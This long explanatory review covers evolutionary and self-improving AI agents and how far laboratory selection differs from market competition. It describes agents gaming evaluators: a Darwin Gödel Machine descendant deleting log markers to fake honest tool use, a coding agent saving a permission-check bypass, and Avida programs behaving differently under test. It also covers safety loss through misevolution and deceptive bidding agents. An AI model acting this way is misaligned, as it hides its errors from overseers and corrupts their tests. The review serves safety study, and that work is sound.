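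Under Darwinian adaptation, both lineages keep their behaviour, and the better one gradually takes over. Under Lamarckian adaptation, members of the badly adapted lineage also learn and pass on what they learned. In the simulations, they close 10% of the remaining gap to the best behaviour in each generation. Agent-directed adaptation adds a search before the learning. The agent tries one or more variants and keeps the one that an outside evaluator judges best. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half.

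Lo and Zhao prove that agent-directed adaptation is fastest in the long run and Darwinian adaptation slowest, provided that

$$\lambda > 1 - e^{-\Delta}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the gap that learning closes per generation and $\Delta$ is the regret of the old behaviour, here 0.081. The right-hand side is the 7.8% shortfall in growth, so learning has to close the gap by a larger percentage than the one by which the old behaviour slows growth. At 10% it just does. Agent-directed adaptation beats Lamarckian adaptation without any such condition, because it is the same process with a search added.

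The table gives the average number of generations each process needed to cut regret to a given fraction of its starting value, over 200,000 simulations.

| Remaining regret | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

These numbers come from parameters that Lo and Zhao chose, not from measurements of real AI systems. The Darwinian figure depends most on how rare the better lineage is at first. The first 90% of the reduction takes 125 of the 145 generations, while the rare lineage grows to a noticeable size. In the paper's approximation for rare lineages, this wait grows with the logarithm of the rarity, so starting from one member in 100 would save about 57 generations. If no member had the right behaviour at the start, Darwinian adaptation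 would never finish, because the model has no mutation.

Lamarckian adaptation can reach low regret sooner even when the ranking condition fails. If learning closed only 5% of the gap per generation, the condition would fail and Darwinian adaptation would be faster in the very long run. But Lamarckian adaptation would still cut the regret to 1% in about 45 generations, compared with 145 for Darwinian adaptation, because it doesn't depend on the growth of a rare lineage.

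Much of the speed of agent-directed adaptation comes from Lo and Zhao's assumption that every variant moves in the right direction. Mutations in real runs often make a program worse, and an evaluator can steer the whole search towards a wrong target, which Lo and Zhao treat as a separate case. They also measure time in generations, which may differ in length. Ten variants cut the time from 6.2 generations to 3.9, but if the agent has to test them one after another, each generation takes longer and the search may finish later.

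Firms learn from their products and pass the lessons on to the next version, so a market is at least partly Lamarckian. Firms also search for improvements on purpose. The Darwinian column may fit a selfish trait that nobody is looking for, since such a trait can spread only if its carriers leave more successors, whether in a laboratory run or in a market. The columns for Darwinian and agent-directed adaptation therefore don't correspond to the market and the laboratory.

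### How slow are markets?

The market figure of 0.78 standard deviations a year includes only the change from one product displacing another. Firms also select between versions of a single product, and this can be much faster.

In a live product test, a firm gives two versions of an assistant to randomly chosen groups of users, then keeps the version that people use more or rate more highly. A service with millions of users can collect enough responses within days. Keeping the better of two versions has a selection intensity of about 0.56. With the market's heritability of 0.3 and one test a week, the trait would move by about 8.8 standard deviations a year, eleven times as fast as in the table. But two versions of one assistant usually differ less than two rival products do. If they differ a tenth as much, the trait would move by 0.88 standard deviations a year, about as much as it does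 through competition between products.

Firms can also train a model on its users' ratings, or on which of its suggestions they accept, without issuing a new release. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* describes a change that made the model's answers more natural and reduced long bulleted lists, while its name stayed the same. A count of releases would miss that change, whatever prompted it.

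Distillation can spread traits between firms. By training its own model on another model's answers, a developer can reproduce some of that model's behaviour without access to its weights. Copying between lineages also weakens Darwinian selection, because a losing firm can adopt the winner's traits instead of disappearing. According to Epoch AI, the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. This short gap suggests that a useful ability doesn't stay with one firm for long, though it isn't evidence that developers caught up through distillation.

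So market selection is slow mainly when whole products compete. Much of the remaining difference in speed arises because a program can score a variant in 100 seconds, while customers need days or weeks to react to one. A laboratory run can therefore select quickly for anything a program can measure, such as solved coding problems. It has little advantage for traits whose success depends on people's reactions over months, such as how attached users become to an assistant, unless it can simulate the users convincingly.

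### From a run to the outside world

A laboratory run can shift a trait by five standard deviations in an afternoon without affecting any customer, because the variants exist only on its operators' computers. A much smaller shift in a popular assistant reaches millions of people. The winner of a run usually affects other people only after someone selects it, tests it, builds it into a product and persuades people to use it.

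These steps limit how much time a fast run can save. Suppose engineers need 12 months to find a better agent by hand, 3 months to test it and 6 months to get it into wide use, or 21 months in all. If a run finds an equally good agent in a week, the search is about 50 times as fast. But the whole process takes a little over 9 months, so the agent reaches users only a little more than twice as fast. To gain more, the firm would have to shorten the testing or the rollout.

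The toy calculation of marginal risk also depends on when a harmful trait comes into use, not when it first appears. Suppose a trait appears in a run in month 1 but comes into use only in month 10, and the market would bring it into use in month 36. The run then brings the harm forward by 26 months, not 35. With a one in ten chance of deployment and one unit of harm a month, that adds 2.6 units to the marginal risk instead of 3.5.

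Some results skip most of these steps. For example, Google could use AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule in its own data centres without waiting for a market. An agent that can reach the internet during a run can also affect the outside world before anyone decides to release it.

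## What an evolutionary run rewards when its objective is flawed

The speed of an evolutionary run helps its designers only if the evaluator measures what they want. A run copies variants according to their scores, so a variant that raises its score in an unintended way leaves as many successors as one that earns the same score by doing the job properly.

Suppose a run breeds coding agents and scores each one by the share of tests its programs pass. Most successful changes add a point or two, but one change in 200 makes an agent delete the tests that fail, which gives it a perfect score. With these invented numbers, the chance of producing such an agent is 5% in a search that tries 10 variants, 39% with 100 and 99% with 1,000. The agent then outscores every agent that leaves the tests alone, and its copies fill the next generation. Trying more variants can therefore make a rare exploit almost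 certain to appear, even though it adds little to the best result for a trait that follows a bell curve.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses the workaround once and keeps no record of it. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for finishing the task, and uses it again in later work. A model trained on that work may learn to do the same. If the evaluator rewards finished tasks and ignores permissions, it favours the agent that saved the workaround.

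They also propose a way to measure how much harm selection itself adds. Let $u_k$ be a variant's share of the proposed changes, $v_k$ its share after selection, and $r_k$ how often it does harm in a fixed outside test. The shift in risk is

$$\Delta_{\text{sel}} = \sum_k v_k r_k - \sum_k u_k r_k$$

If two equally common proposals do harm in 10% and 30% of tests, and the run always keeps the more harmful one, the average rate of harm rises from 20% to 30%, a shift of 10 percentage points. This shift is the covariance term of the Price equation, with harm as the trait and $v_k/u_k$ as relative fitness. It leaves out any harm already common among the proposals. To calculate it, researchers have to keep the rejected variants and test them too, which few runs are set up to do.

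### Searching faster for the wrong thing

Lo and Zhao, whose model ranked three kinds of adaptation by speed, also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. A lineage still does best when a share $p$ of its agents chooses an action, where $p$ is the probability that the action succeeds. But the evaluator's target is now a different share, $\tilde p$, so the agents search and learn toward $\tilde p$. As before, a small second lineage already behaves correctly, and real outcomes determine how many offspring agents in both lineages leave, regardless of the evaluator's target.

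Let $f_t$ be the share of the searching lineage that chooses the action in generation $t$. Lo and Zhao's Theorem 5 begins with the lineage's growth regret as the evaluator would measure it, which falls at the long-run rate

$$-\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\log \mathcal{R}_{\tilde p}(f_t) = -2\log(1-\lambda) + 2G_n$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the gap that learning closes per generation and $G_n$ is the gain from searching among $n$ variants. With the settings of their simulations, the measured regret falls by about 56% per generation with one variant and 76% with ten. These are exactly the rates that a correct evaluator would give, so a chart of the scores gives no warning.

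The lineage's true regret meanwhile settles at a fixed level above zero:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathcal{R}_p(f_t) = \mathcal{R}_p(\tilde p) > 0$$

More search gets the lineage to this level sooner but does not lower it. The population as a whole does recover, because the correctly behaving lineage leaves more offspring and gradually takes over. If $\bar f_t$ is the average behaviour of the whole population, its true regret falls at the rate

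$$-\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\log\mathcal{R}_p(\bar f_t) = 2\mathcal{R}_p(\tilde p)$$

The right-hand side is twice the remaining error, so the correction slows as the error shrinks. The table gives the values for $p = 0.6$.

| Evaluator's target $\tilde p$ | Growth lost per generation | Generations for the population's regret to halve, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0% | 17 |
| 0.55 | 0.5% | 68 |
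| 0.59 | 0.02% | about 1,670 |

In this model, a small error reduces growth less per generation but lasts longer, and the two effects cancel exactly. Nearly every member eventually descends from the correct lineage, which grew at the best possible rate all along. If that lineage started as one member in 10,000, the population ends up one ten-thousandth as large as it would have been if every member had behaved correctly from the start. This is true for any wrong target, although with a small error the full loss takes thousands of generations to build up.

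A laboratory run usually lacks this correction. It copies variants according to their evaluator scores, so it discards those that behave correctly but score worse. Real outcomes matter only once people use the winning variant or check it by other means, and even then they may reward a convincing deception. However, Lo and Zhao assume that the wrong target never changes, whereas an engineer who notices the problem can fix the evaluator and restart the run.

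### Early cases from digital evolution

Researchers had this problem with evolutionary algorithms long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects first-hand accounts from researchers in the field, many of whom had watched their programs exploit bugs or subvert their intentions. In one case, a system called GenProg evolved repairs for a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg found a repair that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

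The case most relevant to safety comes from Avida, a computer world of self-copying programs similar to Tierra. Charles Ofria, one of its developers, wanted to study how the programs cope with harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

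Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose again. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the programs the same inputs, and that they had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs but to copy quickly everywhere else. He then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but some programs now only sometimes did the tasks that sped up their copying, so they passed the test by chance and benefited later. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each lineage in the main environment and removing any program that became faster than its ancestors.

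None of these programs could plan or understand that someone was testing them. Ofria's test removed the fast copiers it could detect and left the rest. Selection can therefore produce programs that behave differently when tested, without anything like an intention to deceive.

Two conditions made this possible in Avida. Fast copying was an advantage outside the test, and the programs' inputs differed between the test and the main environment. A run with a single evaluator lacks the first condition, because a variant gains nothing from what it does elsewhere. But a developer might breed agents for high performance and remove any that fail a separate safety test. If some unsafe behaviour improves performance, agents that avoid it only during the safety test will leave the most successors, so the test could select for agents that evade it.

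The collection doesn't show how often such things happen, because researchers contributed their most surprising stories and nobody counted the runs in which the evaluator worked as intended.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A more recent case involves agents that edit their own code. The Gödel machine was a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests on coding benchmarks.

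The run starts with one simple agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The language model never changes. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. The parent reads its own test records, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code. The modified copy, its child, joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

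After 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. The run took about two weeks. The improvements were mostly sensible engineering, such as editing a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file, or making several attempts and using a language model to pick the best. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a run that always discarded worse performers would have lost them.

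These gains are at least partly real, because they carried over to tests that the run did not use for selection. The best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9% of the tasks on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The new code also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised the score on 200 SWE-bench tasks from 19% to 59.5%.

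The run that used Polyglot for selection shows a milder version of the problem. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided selection, but the best agent solved only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The original agent had scored about the same on both sets, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full benchmark. Luck in the selection tests could explain this gap without any cheating.

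In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues instead scored agents on how well they dealt with invented tool use. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a very long input, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and a made-up result as ordinary text. For example, it would report that all tests had passed without having run any. Some of the agents found real solutions, but Lo and Zhao recount that one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers in its logs that the evaluator used to detect invented tool use.

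Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking. It fits Lo and Zhao's theorem only loosely, because the theorem describes gradual movement towards a wrong target, while this agent removed the means of measuring its error. It is more like the invented example, in which an agent deletes failing tests. This is a single reported case, and the agents in that run could edit code that the evaluator relied on. The hack would have been much harder if the evaluator had recorded tool calls where the agent could not alter them.

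Zhang and colleagues kept all the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits, and found no evidence of malicious behaviour. Deleting the markers still matters for safety because it affected a safety measure. Anyone who trusted the score would have concluded that the lineage had become more honest about its tool use, and the parent-selection rule would have favoured the agent.

### Later designs and their safety

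According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent and all its descendants (its clade) are. This could help a run keep an agent that scores poorly now but has excellent descendants. If the benchmark is flawed, it could also give an agent credit for descendants that cheat.

Hyperagents, which can edit the procedure they use for making changes, may carry a different risk. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that the system performed better in several fields, but a better score is no evidence that an agent still stays within its limits. Gong and colleagues point out that keeping one unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it, whereas removing the security check from the update procedure affects every later update. A test written for the original procedure may also miss the kinds of variants that a revised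 procedure produces.

Gong and colleagues recommend testing successive agents on a fixed outside test, and comparing a run that keeps updating with an otherwise identical run in which researchers have frozen updates. They also recommend removing the original source of an unsafe behavior and checking whether the agent's descendants still show it. They conclude that most existing methods give only partial evidence about whether safety survives sustained self-improvement.

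### Losses of safety without selection

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measure safety in a wide range of agents that change themselves. They call it "misevolution" when such changes lead to unintended harm, and they test four pathways: changes to the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow. Most of these agents, like Live-SWE-Agent, update themselves without selection among competing versions.

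| What changes | Systems tested | Selection among versions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Absolute-Zero, AgentGen, SEAgent | No, the model trains itself | Safety fell in every model that trained on data it had generated |
| Memory | SE-Agent | No, the agent stores lessons from past work | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools | Agents that make and reuse tools | No, the agent adds to its toolset | Agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of later tasks |
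| Workflow | AFlow | Yes, a search scores many workflows | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

The memory experiments show that proxy gaming can arise without selection between agents. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then adopted the rule that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety declined sharply. In another experiment, leading models acted against the interests of users or firms in more than 60% of cases when they had a memory of past successes, and never without one. The researchers wrote those memories themselves, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an agent would acquire such memories on its own.

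In the tool tests, an agent made a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task with a security risk, such as unpacking a file that could overwrite a password file. The 65.5% is the average unsafe rate across eight models. The tests did not measure a loss of safety over time, and there is no figure for agents that had not made a tool beforehand.

AFlow is the only system in the table that searches among competing versions. It began with a workflow that only asked a language model for an answer. Over 20 iterations it tested altered workflows on coding problems, and Shao and colleagues used the one that performed best. This workflow generated three answers and chose between them in an ensemble step. For requests for malicious software, that step tended to select more detailed answers, which were often more harmful. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

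AFlow's search scored workflows on coding and ignored safety. A harmful side effect spread along with a useful trait, as with the sorting programs that happened to skip their log files, and nobody gamed the score. Shao and colleagues tested the safety of only the original and final workflows. The shift that Gong and colleagues define can't be calculated without safety results for the rejected ones. The language model may have proposed mostly ensembles, with selection adding little. An engineer could also easily have built the same ensemble by hand, since taking the best of several answers is a common technique. When Shao and colleagues added a safety instruction to the ensemble step, harmful requests still succeeded 77.5% of the time.

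Refusal rates are also weak evidence about selfish traits. A model that writes malicious code on request is dangerous if a malicious user has access to it, but its compliance may not help it spread.

### Does ordinary training do the same?

Reinforcement learning also produces proxy gaming, so if ordinary training is the baseline, only what an evolutionary run adds counts as marginal risk. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which models that learned to game their rewards during reinforcement learning later misbehaved more broadly. Agents outside evolutionary runs also targeted their graders in 2026, including a group of OpenAI agents that the research organisation METR investigated.

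One of the few direct comparisons favours evolution. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained language models with an evolution strategy, a method that makes many slightly altered copies of a model and combines the successful changes. In each generation, they made 30 copies and added random noise to all of their weights. They scored every copy and moved the original model towards the noise that had scored well:

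$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $N$ is the number of copies, $\varepsilon_n$ is the noise in copy $n$, $Z_n$ is how far that copy's score lies above or below the average, and $\alpha$ is the step size. All 30 copies in the next generation therefore descend from one blended parent, unlike the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's branching archive.

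To compare side effects, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B to give short answers. The reward was very easy to game because it depended only on the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. If the model was asked to name a primary colour and the shortest correct answer was "Red", any three characters would earn full marks, while the correct answer "Blue" would lose a point.

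The researchers compared the evolution strategy with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers and strengthens those that score above the group's average. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols, until the researchers added a large enough penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. Models trained with the evolution strategy earned similar rewards without this penalty, but never produced nonsense.

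This evidence is encouraging but thin, since it comes from one model and one task, with four runs per setting. The main results include eight evolutionary runs, and if the evolution strategy gamed the reward in 30% of runs, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no gaming in any of the eight. Neither method gamed the reward when the penalty was strong enough, and developers often use the penalty in practice.

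Qiu and colleagues suggest that the evolution strategy is less likely to settle on an exploit because it favours groups of similar models that score well on average. Suppose an exploit scores 100, but only one in 20 slightly altered copies still manages it and the rest score zero, for an average of 5. The method would strongly favour an honest solution that scores 60 and whose altered copies average 55. The researchers say there is still no direct evidence for their broader explanation that the noise smooths out a jagged reward.

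Even if they are right, the protection may not extend to runs that evolve code. An agent that deletes its log markers passes that exact change to its descendants, and the exploit will still work after most small edits elsewhere in the code. An evolution strategy can also reward an exploit that works for almost every variant.

A later paper, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), reports that models trained with an evolution strategy moved much further from the original model than models trained with GRPO, and got worse at tasks they could do before. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) notes that this research used smaller models, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and attributes the forgetting to larger changes spread over more of the weights. The forgetting result seems to conflict with Qiu and colleagues' result, in which the evolution strategy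 stayed closer to the original model's behaviour than GRPO did. The forgetting experiments did not test for proxy gaming. But a model that can forget old tasks might also forget its safety training, so a method that leads to less proxy gaming is not necessarily safer overall.

People can read evolved code, which is an advantage over trained weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records each change and which agent made it, so a researcher who finds an exploit can look up where it began and which later agents inherited it. Reinforcement learning spreads its changes over billions of weights, where they are much harder to interpret. But Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's code too complex for people to follow.

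## Runs in which AI systems compete with one another

An engineer who finds a flaw in an evaluator can rewrite the evaluator. Flaws in selection are harder to fix when the evolving systems compete directly, because each system's success depends on the others and nobody specifies which traits should win. These runs resemble a market more than any other laboratory runs do, so they are the hardest case for the claim that breeding and market competition reward different traits.

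### How fitness becomes relative

When AI systems compete directly, what an agent must do to score higher depends on its opponents. When agents are scored separately on test problems, the others affect only whether an agent's score is high enough for it to leave successors. A coding agent that solves 60 of 100 problems scores 60 however good the other agents are.

Core War, a programming game from 1984, is a simple example. Small programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to make each other crash. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, define the fitness of warrior $i$ in a battle of $N$ warriors and $\mathcal{T}$ time steps as

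$$F_i = \sum_{\tau=1}^{\mathcal{T}} \frac{N}{\mathcal{T}}\,\frac{A^i_\tau}{\sum_j A^j_\tau}$$

where $A^i_\tau$ is 1 if the warrior is still running at step $\tau$ and 0 if it has crashed. At each step, the survivors share a fixed amount of fitness. If two warriors both last the whole battle, each gets 1. If one makes the other crash halfway through, it gets 1.5 and its victim gets 0.5.

As long as at least one warrior survives, the scores add up to $N$, so the average is always 1. A population of excellent warriors has the same average as a population of clumsy ones, so researchers need to test the warriors against outside opponents to find out whether they are improving. A warrior can also raise its score by crashing its rivals, even if it has become no better at surviving.

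An arms race develops when each successful strategy changes the conditions that made it succeed. Suppose most warriors attack by scattering crash instructions through memory. A warrior that copies itself to many places survives these attacks and leaves more successors. Once such copiers are common, a warrior that searches for copies before it attacks has the advantage. As searchers spread, warriors that can hide from them gain the advantage. Biologists call this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

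Training language models can have the same effect. In *PopuLoRA* (2026), one population of adapters, the teachers, sets reasoning problems and another, the students, tries to solve them. The lead alternated throughout training, as the teachers' problems became too hard for the students and the students then caught up.

### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra because he wanted open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and often more complex forms without a predefined goal. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) argues that a simulator that selects by built-in criteria can never be as creative as nature, because its organisms cannot "invent their own fitness functions".

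Tierra started with one program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, in a memory that could hold about 60,000 instructions. Programs took short turns on the processor. When they filled about 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper began deleting them, generally starting with old programs and those that had made many errors. Random copying errors made the copies vary.

Programs could run their neighbours' code but not overwrite it. Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, describes how this led to parasites. One mutation could make a program treat a marker in its middle as its end, so that it copied only its first 45 instructions. The offspring lacked the copying routine and used a neighbour's instead. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions the system executed. The memory held about 375 programs, each needing about 800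 instructions to copy itself, so three million instructions allowed only about ten rounds of copying.

Some hosts of 79 instructions then evolved resistance. When Ray placed a parasite between two of these hosts, it reproduced a little and soon disappeared. The same parasite could coexist indefinitely with the original program. Later a parasite of 51 instructions got around the resistance. Ray tested 14 other parasites of that length, and none could.

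Other hosts captured the parasites' processor time to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Their descendants included programs that could reproduce only next to similar programs, and programs 27 instructions long that exploited this cooperation. The arms race took about a billion executed instructions.

Ray designed none of these traits, but his rules made them possible. This kind of parasite could exist only because programs could run each other's code. He also decided how much processor time large programs received. Rules that favoured small programs produced many small parasites. In one run that favoured large programs, they grew to more than 23,000 instructions.

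According to the abstract of Müller and colleagues' paper in The Living Library, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Tierra is good evidence for cheating and parasitism. But its parasites took processor time from other programs, not from people, so they were not selfish in the sense that matters for human safety.

Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer because self-copying programs that evolved in real machine code might be hard to eradicate. He also thought that real machine code might hardly evolve, since almost any random change breaks it. This fragility offers less protection against programs changed by language models, which can write changes that still work.

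### The Digital Red Queen

Ray thought that Core War programs could copy themselves but were unlikely to ever evolve. Other researchers later evolved such programs by random mutation, mostly in smaller versions of the game. Kumar and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write the mutations.

Each run began with one human-written warrior. In the first round, the model wrote and altered many candidates, and the run kept the one that did best against the starting warrior. In the second round, new candidates had to fight both earlier warriors, and the list of opponents kept growing. There were 96 runs with different starting warriors. The full runs produced 1,920 archives of candidates, which suggests 20 rounds each.

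In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved warriors for 1,000 iterations against a single, fixed human-written opponent, and repeated this for 294 opponents. Of these opponents, 96.3% lost to or drew with at least one evolved warrior. But the average warrior beat or drew with only 27.9% of them, so most had specialised. In the runs with many rounds, warriors became steadily better against human-written opponents they had never faced.

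The warriors' results against each opponent also became more alike, while their code stayed as varied as before. This convergence was weak and showed up only across many runs. Arms races can also produce cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer cycles when new warriors had to beat as many as ten previous champions instead of only the latest one.

The best warriors tended to start many parallel processes, since an opponent has to stop all of them to win. The fitness formula rewards survival but has no term for parallel processes. Competition therefore produced programs that were hard for their rivals to shut down, although the programs had no concept of being shut down. The researchers could still stop the simulator at any time.

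Earlier champions never changed, so only their challengers evolved. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve together in future, which would be closer to a market in which rivals respond.

### Evolution or role-play?

Experiments with language-model agents are harder to interpret than those with Core War because a model was trained on many stories about survival and may play the role its prompt suggests. A behaviour has evolved only if selection made it more common. If it already appears in the first generation, it probably comes from the model's training or the prompt.

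In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents moved around a simulated world with plenty of resources. They reproduced without being told to, and their population grew exponentially over 200 steps. The researchers interpret this as a sign of intrinsic reproductive drives, but they had added reproduction to the available actions and removed attacking and sharing. Very few agents died, so there was also little selection through survival. Role-play explains the result at least as well as an intrinsic drive does.

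Even without hints about how to behave, a language model can easily recognise a survival game from a prompt that describes its situation. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) left out such hints in a world where agents die if they run out of food, but the prompt still listed each agent's health, resources, neighbours and possible actions.

Other experiments lack some part of evolution. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) put four agents in a survival scenario for at most 13 turns, which is far too short to show selection over many generations. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) started with eight agents and ran for 80 steps, with reproduction and a maximum age of 20. Some moral types survived and others died out, but the researchers had defined the types beforehand.

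*Evolving Deception* (2026) comes closer to commercial competition. Agents based on six language models bid against each other in 50 scenarios and revised their strategies after reflecting on the results. They drifted towards deception even where honest strategies could succeed, and deceptive agents won bids even though their abilities had not improved. According to the paper, this happened because deceptive strategies work across many tasks, while honest ones often fail outside the situation in which the agent learned them. The drift was more than a first reaction to the prompt, but it came from agents learning from experience, not from selection.

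The clearest case of selection comes from *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). A language model altered the agents' prompts, and the simulated market determined which prompts spread. The prompts evolved towards undesirable behaviour even though the run had no fitness function. The agents may have been playing the part of traders, but they could not have been acting out a story about evolution, because they did not know that they were under selection. To measure how much selection contributed, researchers could repeat such a run with successors assigned at random and see whether the prompts change in the same way.

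### Creativity and control

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) sets out the main safety argument about open-ended search, the wider family of methods that includes open-ended evolution. It distinguishes what the designer wants, what the run rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. A designer who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy directly, but in an open-ended search the reward is often a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something useful.

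Ecoffet and colleagues use biological evolution as an example, viewing it as if it were a project to create intelligence. It rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced humans, who then invented birth control. A run can therefore produce results its designer didn't want, either because it rewards the wrong thing or because the agents pursue something other than what it rewards. Ecoffet and colleagues don't think it is always bad for agents to pursue something else, since much of what people value has little to do with reproduction.

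They argue that creativity and control conflict. A research community with complete freedom may discover dangerous weapons along with useful technology, while a central agency that controls every project may discover very little. Likewise, a search restricted enough to be predictable may never find the surprising solutions it was run to find.

Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether this tension can be resolved. Breeders have made foxes tame in about 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. In one experiment that Ecoffet and colleagues propose, researchers would split a run into several copies with different random seeds and see how far the copies diverge. The 96 Core War runs are a rough version of this test, although they had different starting points. Their results suggest that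 researchers may be able to predict roughly what the winners can do, but not their code.

A later paper, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues' *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2025), makes the argument more formal. Let $L_t(s)$ be the expected error when an observer who has watched a system until time $t$ predicts what it will produce at time $s$. The system is open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable. Novelty means that for any $t < t'$ there is a later time $t^*$ with

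$$L_t(t^*) > L_t(t')$$

so an observer who stops watching will eventually meet products that are harder to predict. Learnability means that for all $t < t' < t^*$

$$L_{t'}(t^*) < L_t(t^*)$$

so an observer who watches for longer makes better predictions. Random noise doesn't qualify, because studying it doesn't help.

If a system is open-ended in this sense, a safety test can go out of date, since products that looked acceptable when tested may be a poor guide to later ones. The later products may surprise us and still be harmless. Learnability makes continued testing a partial remedy. Sheth and colleagues recommend oversight that adapts along with the system, and limits on how much successive products may change.

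They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two must worsen the third. They don't derive this from their definition, and it seems too strong. A Core War run can become faster and produce more novel programs without endangering anyone, because its programs cannot run outside the simulator. The trade-off is more convincing once people use what a run produces, because testing it carefully takes time.

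Sheth and colleagues argue that even if competing agents settle into cooperation by themselves in a controlled experiment, that cooperation may not last in a longer or less restricted one. Tierra supports their argument, since cheats eventually exploited its cooperative programs.

*Evolving AI* (2026), a commentary on Müller and colleagues' paper, takes the more pessimistic view that control is practically impossible. It compares controls on evolving AI to antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria. But variants that evade controls spread only if they leave successors, as they did in Avida. The operators of an isolated run can delete every variant, whereas doctors can't eliminate all bacteria. The commentary's doubt about isolation is harder to answer, because a deceptive system might appear safe until its operators release it.

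### What carries over to markets

Markets share the rivalry of these runs, and no one decides in advance which traits will win. But buyers can refuse to deal with a product that has cheated them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses an equation that helps to show how much this matters. The study starts with equal numbers of cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising agents and updates their shares by

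$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\left[(A\mathbf{x})_i - \mathbf{x}^{T}A\mathbf{x}\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of type $i$, and $\mathbf{x}$ lists the shares of all types. The matrix $A$ gives the payoff of each type against every other. A type spreads if its expected payoff, $(A\mathbf{x})_i$, is above the population's average, $\mathbf{x}^{T}A\mathbf{x}$.

In an example with invented payoffs, two honest traders each earn 3 from a deal, while a cheat earns 5 from an honest partner. If almost everyone is honest, the average payoff is about 3, so a rare cheat spreads. If honest traders recognise a cheat with probability $r$ and refuse to deal, the cheat earns nothing from those encounters. Its expected payoff falls to $5(1-r)$, and it can no longer spread once $r$ is above 0.4. Imperfect reputation can therefore stop cheats from spreading, but it also gives an advantage to cheats that are harder to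 recognise.

Fines could further reduce the cheat's gains, and a developer can remove a harmful trait from its product before customers abandon it. Tierra and Core War had no such responses. A simulated market that leaves them out will probably overstate the gains from cheating in a real market, though real buyers may take longer than simulated ones to notice the cheating.

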